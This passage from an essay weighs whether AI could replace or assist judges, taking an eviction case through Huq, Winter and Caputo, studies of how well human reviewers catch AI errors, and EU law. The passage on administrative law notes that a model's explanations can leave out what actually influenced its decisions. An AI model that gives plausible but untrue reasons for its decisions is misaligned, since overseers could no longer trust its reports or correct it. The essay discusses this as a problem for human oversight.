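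AI agents could cause the opposite problem. An agent that can appeal in a second, at no cost, might appeal every case its client loses. Human judges would then get most of the caseload back, and they would probably respond by charging fees or requiring permission to appeal, which would again keep out the people least able to cope. The number of human hearings would depend more on how companies had set up their agents than on how many decisions were wrong.

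### Letting the parties choose

Dividing decisions by consent avoids imposing AI on anyone. The tenant might well prefer an AI judge that decides within the hour, especially if she thinks the maintenance log proves her case.

A landlord may make the choice to give up a human judge for a tenant, in clause 23 of a lease she signs because she needs somewhere to live. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points to research on privacy, where the law also relies heavily on consent. People value their data differently depending on whether someone offers to buy it or asks them to pay to protect it, and they accept small immediate rewards in exchange for a permanent loss. A tenant offered $10 off her first month's rent might give up a human judge just as readily.

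A legislature could let people choose between an AI and a human judge only after a dispute has begun. EU law on out-of-court consumer disputes already takes this approach by not holding consumers to an earlier agreement that would keep them out of court. But the two sides may still disagree. If either can insist on a human, a tenant with no defence will want the slower judge, even if the landlord is losing money and wants the AI.

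### Huq's doubts about a right to a human

Each of these lines assumes that people are entitled to a human decision in at least some cases. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a general justification for such a right and found none. He considered accuracy, people's interest in taking part and being given reasons, the worry that machines don't reason or treat people as individuals, and the effects of automation on society.

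Huq describes an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She needed a human to look at her case, and one conscientious person did and found the error. But Huq also describes Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents. With humans choosing instead, the city found far fewer bad pipes, so residents would have been better off if it had kept the tool.

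Huq shares the fear that automation gives more power to states and large companies. He doubts that an individual right would help much, because scattered and vulnerable people would have to use it often enough to change how powerful organisations behave. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards, and lawyers would still need to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

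Under such a right, the tenant could demand to know how often the court misreads maintenance logs, and the state would have to fix the fault for everyone. That would help many more tenants than one human hearing would. But she would need an expert to test the system, and the expert would need access to it.

Huq's argument gives only limited support to full delegation. He thinks machines suit high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, which excludes many of the matters that now go to trial. He also considers them unfit, now and for the foreseeable future, for decisions with an ethical element, so a human would still decide what counts as "a reasonable time". He was writing about systems that predict outcomes such as re-arrest. Language models can now produce arguments about what is reasonable, which weakens the technical part of his case but doesn't resolve whose values should decide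 the matter.

### Winter's fear for independent courts

Christoph Winter, in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, is also hopeful that AI could promote equal treatment. He relies on an algorithm that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained on the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, following its bail recommendations cut missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Winter adds that such a system shows voters choices that judges never state explicitly, such as how much crime to accept in return for jailing fewer people.

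He cautions that if a much more capable AI replaced the judges while humans went on making the laws, which is roughly the division by function, the AI court would have little democratic standing of its own. Legislators could use this as a reason to write ever more specific rules and leave the court less discretion. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislators who wrote the rule or bought the system, and the legislators would tighten the rules again. Eventually, the court might have no independence left.

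Suppose a parliament friendly to landlords orders the eviction court to ignore broken boilers. Human judges might interpret the order narrowly or, in many countries, hold it unconstitutional. An AI court could do the same in principle, but the politicians it ruled against might be able to replace it through a software update.

Winter presents this as a risk, not a forecast, and he rejects a different version of the worry from the legal scholar Jon Michaels, who fears that without human judges there would soon be no community of lawyers to notice abuses of power. Winter replies that people might then pay more attention to general rules and less to sensational cases. More detailed statutes could also strengthen democracy, since voters can remove legislators. But independent courts mainly protect people who are outvoted, as tenants facing eviction could be because they are few. A society that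 drew the line by function would therefore have good reason to keep human judges at least for constitutional questions.

### Conditions from administrative law

Legislatures already hand decisions to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how American law controls government agencies, which may also drift from the purpose their creators had in mind. He is writing about the governance of AI, not about courts, and calls his analysis preliminary. He draws several conditions from the law on agencies:

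- The delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, set out in an "intelligible principle" that guides the decisions.
- People should design the rules on some matters themselves, or at least closely direct and oversee the AI that does. His examples are critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.
- The system should follow a fixed procedure and give its true reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards.
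- The public should be able to comment on proposed rules, and the system should have to respond.

For risk thresholds, Caputo suggests that AI could do the research and propose a figure, while an accountable person might still decide whether to accept it. He doesn't ask for a human to approve every decision.

A parliament could apply these conditions to the repair table. It would tell an AI agency to set repair periods that keep homes fit to live in at a reasonable cost, but it would decide the grounds for eviction itself. The agency would publish a draft with reasons, and landlords and tenants would have sixty days to object. This would take longer than an overnight update but far less time than most legislation.

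The first condition is weaker than it sounds. The US Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for giving agencies too little guidance only twice, both times in 1935, and has accepted principles as vague as "the public interest". A parliament that wanted real control over an AI agency would have to give it much more precise guidance. The demand for true reasons is also hard to meet as long as models' explanations can leave out what influenced their decisions. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually give people better assurance than they get from human officials.

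### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Many proposals rely on a person to approve or reject the AI's decisions. Worledge and colleagues tested this in Los Angeles on requests for default judgments, which a creditor can win when the debtor doesn't respond. Court staff there have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in the sample, although six had defects that should have stopped them.

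The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that indicated whether each requirement was met and quoted the passages it relied on. They had 66 law students review real files, some with the assistant and some without. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the creditor's requests didn't match, compared with 11 for students working alone. They also noticed most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right.

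Averaged over the seven requirements in the study, the assistant raised the students' accuracy from about 88% to 94%. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students' involvement added only about one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had ten minutes for each file and used the tool for only one session. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether reviewers stay alert.

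Reviewers did worse in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and doubted 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

False alarms matter more as AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer catches a share c of its errors but also reverses a share f of its correct decisions. The share of wrong decisions after review is:

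e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The table uses the *EduPanel* rates, with c at 44% and f at 10%, and assumes that reviewers reverse every decision they doubt.

| AI's error rate | Wrong decisions in 10,000 before review | Wrong decisions in 10,000 after review |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,380 |
| 5% | 500 | 1,230 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,046 |

At these rates, review does more harm than good once the AI is wrong in fewer than about 18.5% of cases. The rates are surely too pessimistic for the Los Angeles files, where review did no visible harm even though the system was already right 93% of the time. The students there could check a quotation against the page. A judge could likewise check whether the plumber came twice, but she could not look up whether seven weeks was "reasonable".

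A sensible judge who disagrees with a system that is nearly always right will suspect that she is the one who is wrong. If she defers, her review adds nothing, and if she doesn't, she will usually make the decision worse. Better training won't remove this problem, because it comes from the gap between her accuracy and the system's.

Reviewers check a machine's work less when they believe it rarely makes mistakes. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewers, who appear to have been AI models and not people, checked drafts of which 30% contained errors. They looked something up in all 40 reviews when told the true rate, but in only 11 of 40 when told the rate was 3%. With the 3% figure, a wrong number reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs.

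Volokh would let an AI move from drafting to judging once human judges almost never changed its drafts. That record would be weak evidence if the judges had stopped checking. *Counting the Bandages* recommends counting careful audits instead. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n independent audits is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/q. A court willing to tolerate one wrongful eviction in 1,000 would therefore need about 3,000 consecutive audits without an error before it dropped human review.

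### Judges who ignore the software

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, is not universal. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. It finds that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, partly because judges often override them. Few studies show whether the overrides make decisions better or worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

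These judges kept control of their decisions, but they may have lost much of the benefit estimated in Kleinberg's simulations, because that benefit depends on judges following the advice.

A judge probably finds a finished draft harder to ignore than a score, since rejecting the draft means writing another. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs or revises each ruling, and the department investigates every disagreement. The investigations could reveal faults in the software, but they also make it easier for a busy referee to agree than to revise.

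Growing caseloads push in the same direction. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 debt requests a year, which take about 2,000 hours at four minutes each. The research assistants who audited old files for the study needed 14.1 minutes per file. At that pace, the court would need about 7,000 hours a year, or about 14,000 if AI helps creditors file twice as many claims.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the machine's, give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and have enough time to think. Someone could audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the machine. Most of these measures take up the time that AI was meant to save, so a court would have time for them in some eviction and prison cases, but not for every parking fine.

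### What the law requires

Governments have mostly endorsed human review without settling how good it must be. *The right to human decision* finds that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and others have all backed some right to human review of important automated decisions. Huq cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

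The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The regulation doesn't cover criminal investigations.

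Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises Article 22 for giving no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A housing court might therefore not escape Article 22 by having a judge sign whatever the software produced. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even when a human could have made the same decision.

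The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk, along with similar systems used in out-of-court dispute resolution. The high-risk category excludes purely administrative uses. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override them and stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not list AI judges among its banned practices, but one of its recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding by themselves, says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

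European judges and ministers have taken a firmer line. In July 2024, the EU's justice ministers agreed to limit AI to specific tasks such as translation, research and case management, according to Agence Europe's *Member State ministers are ready to work towards better use of AI*. In *Our view on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Slovakia's highest administrative court rules out AI as the autonomous author of a decision on the merits.

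The Association of European Administrative Judges takes the strictest position, declaring in its *Ljubljana Statement on AI* (2025) that AI "shall never replace human judges", however good it becomes. But it also wants judges to help design and train better AI tools, and warns that if they wait and see, colleagues will secretly use uncontrolled ones. The statement has no legal force, and the association's members have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs.

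The association also holds that judges cannot be liable for "IT deficiencies" in the tools their justice system gives them. This is fair to a judge who couldn't have known about a fault. But if it also excused a judge who signed the tenant's eviction without opening the maintenance log, the tenant would have a human judge only in name, and nobody would be accountable for the mistake.
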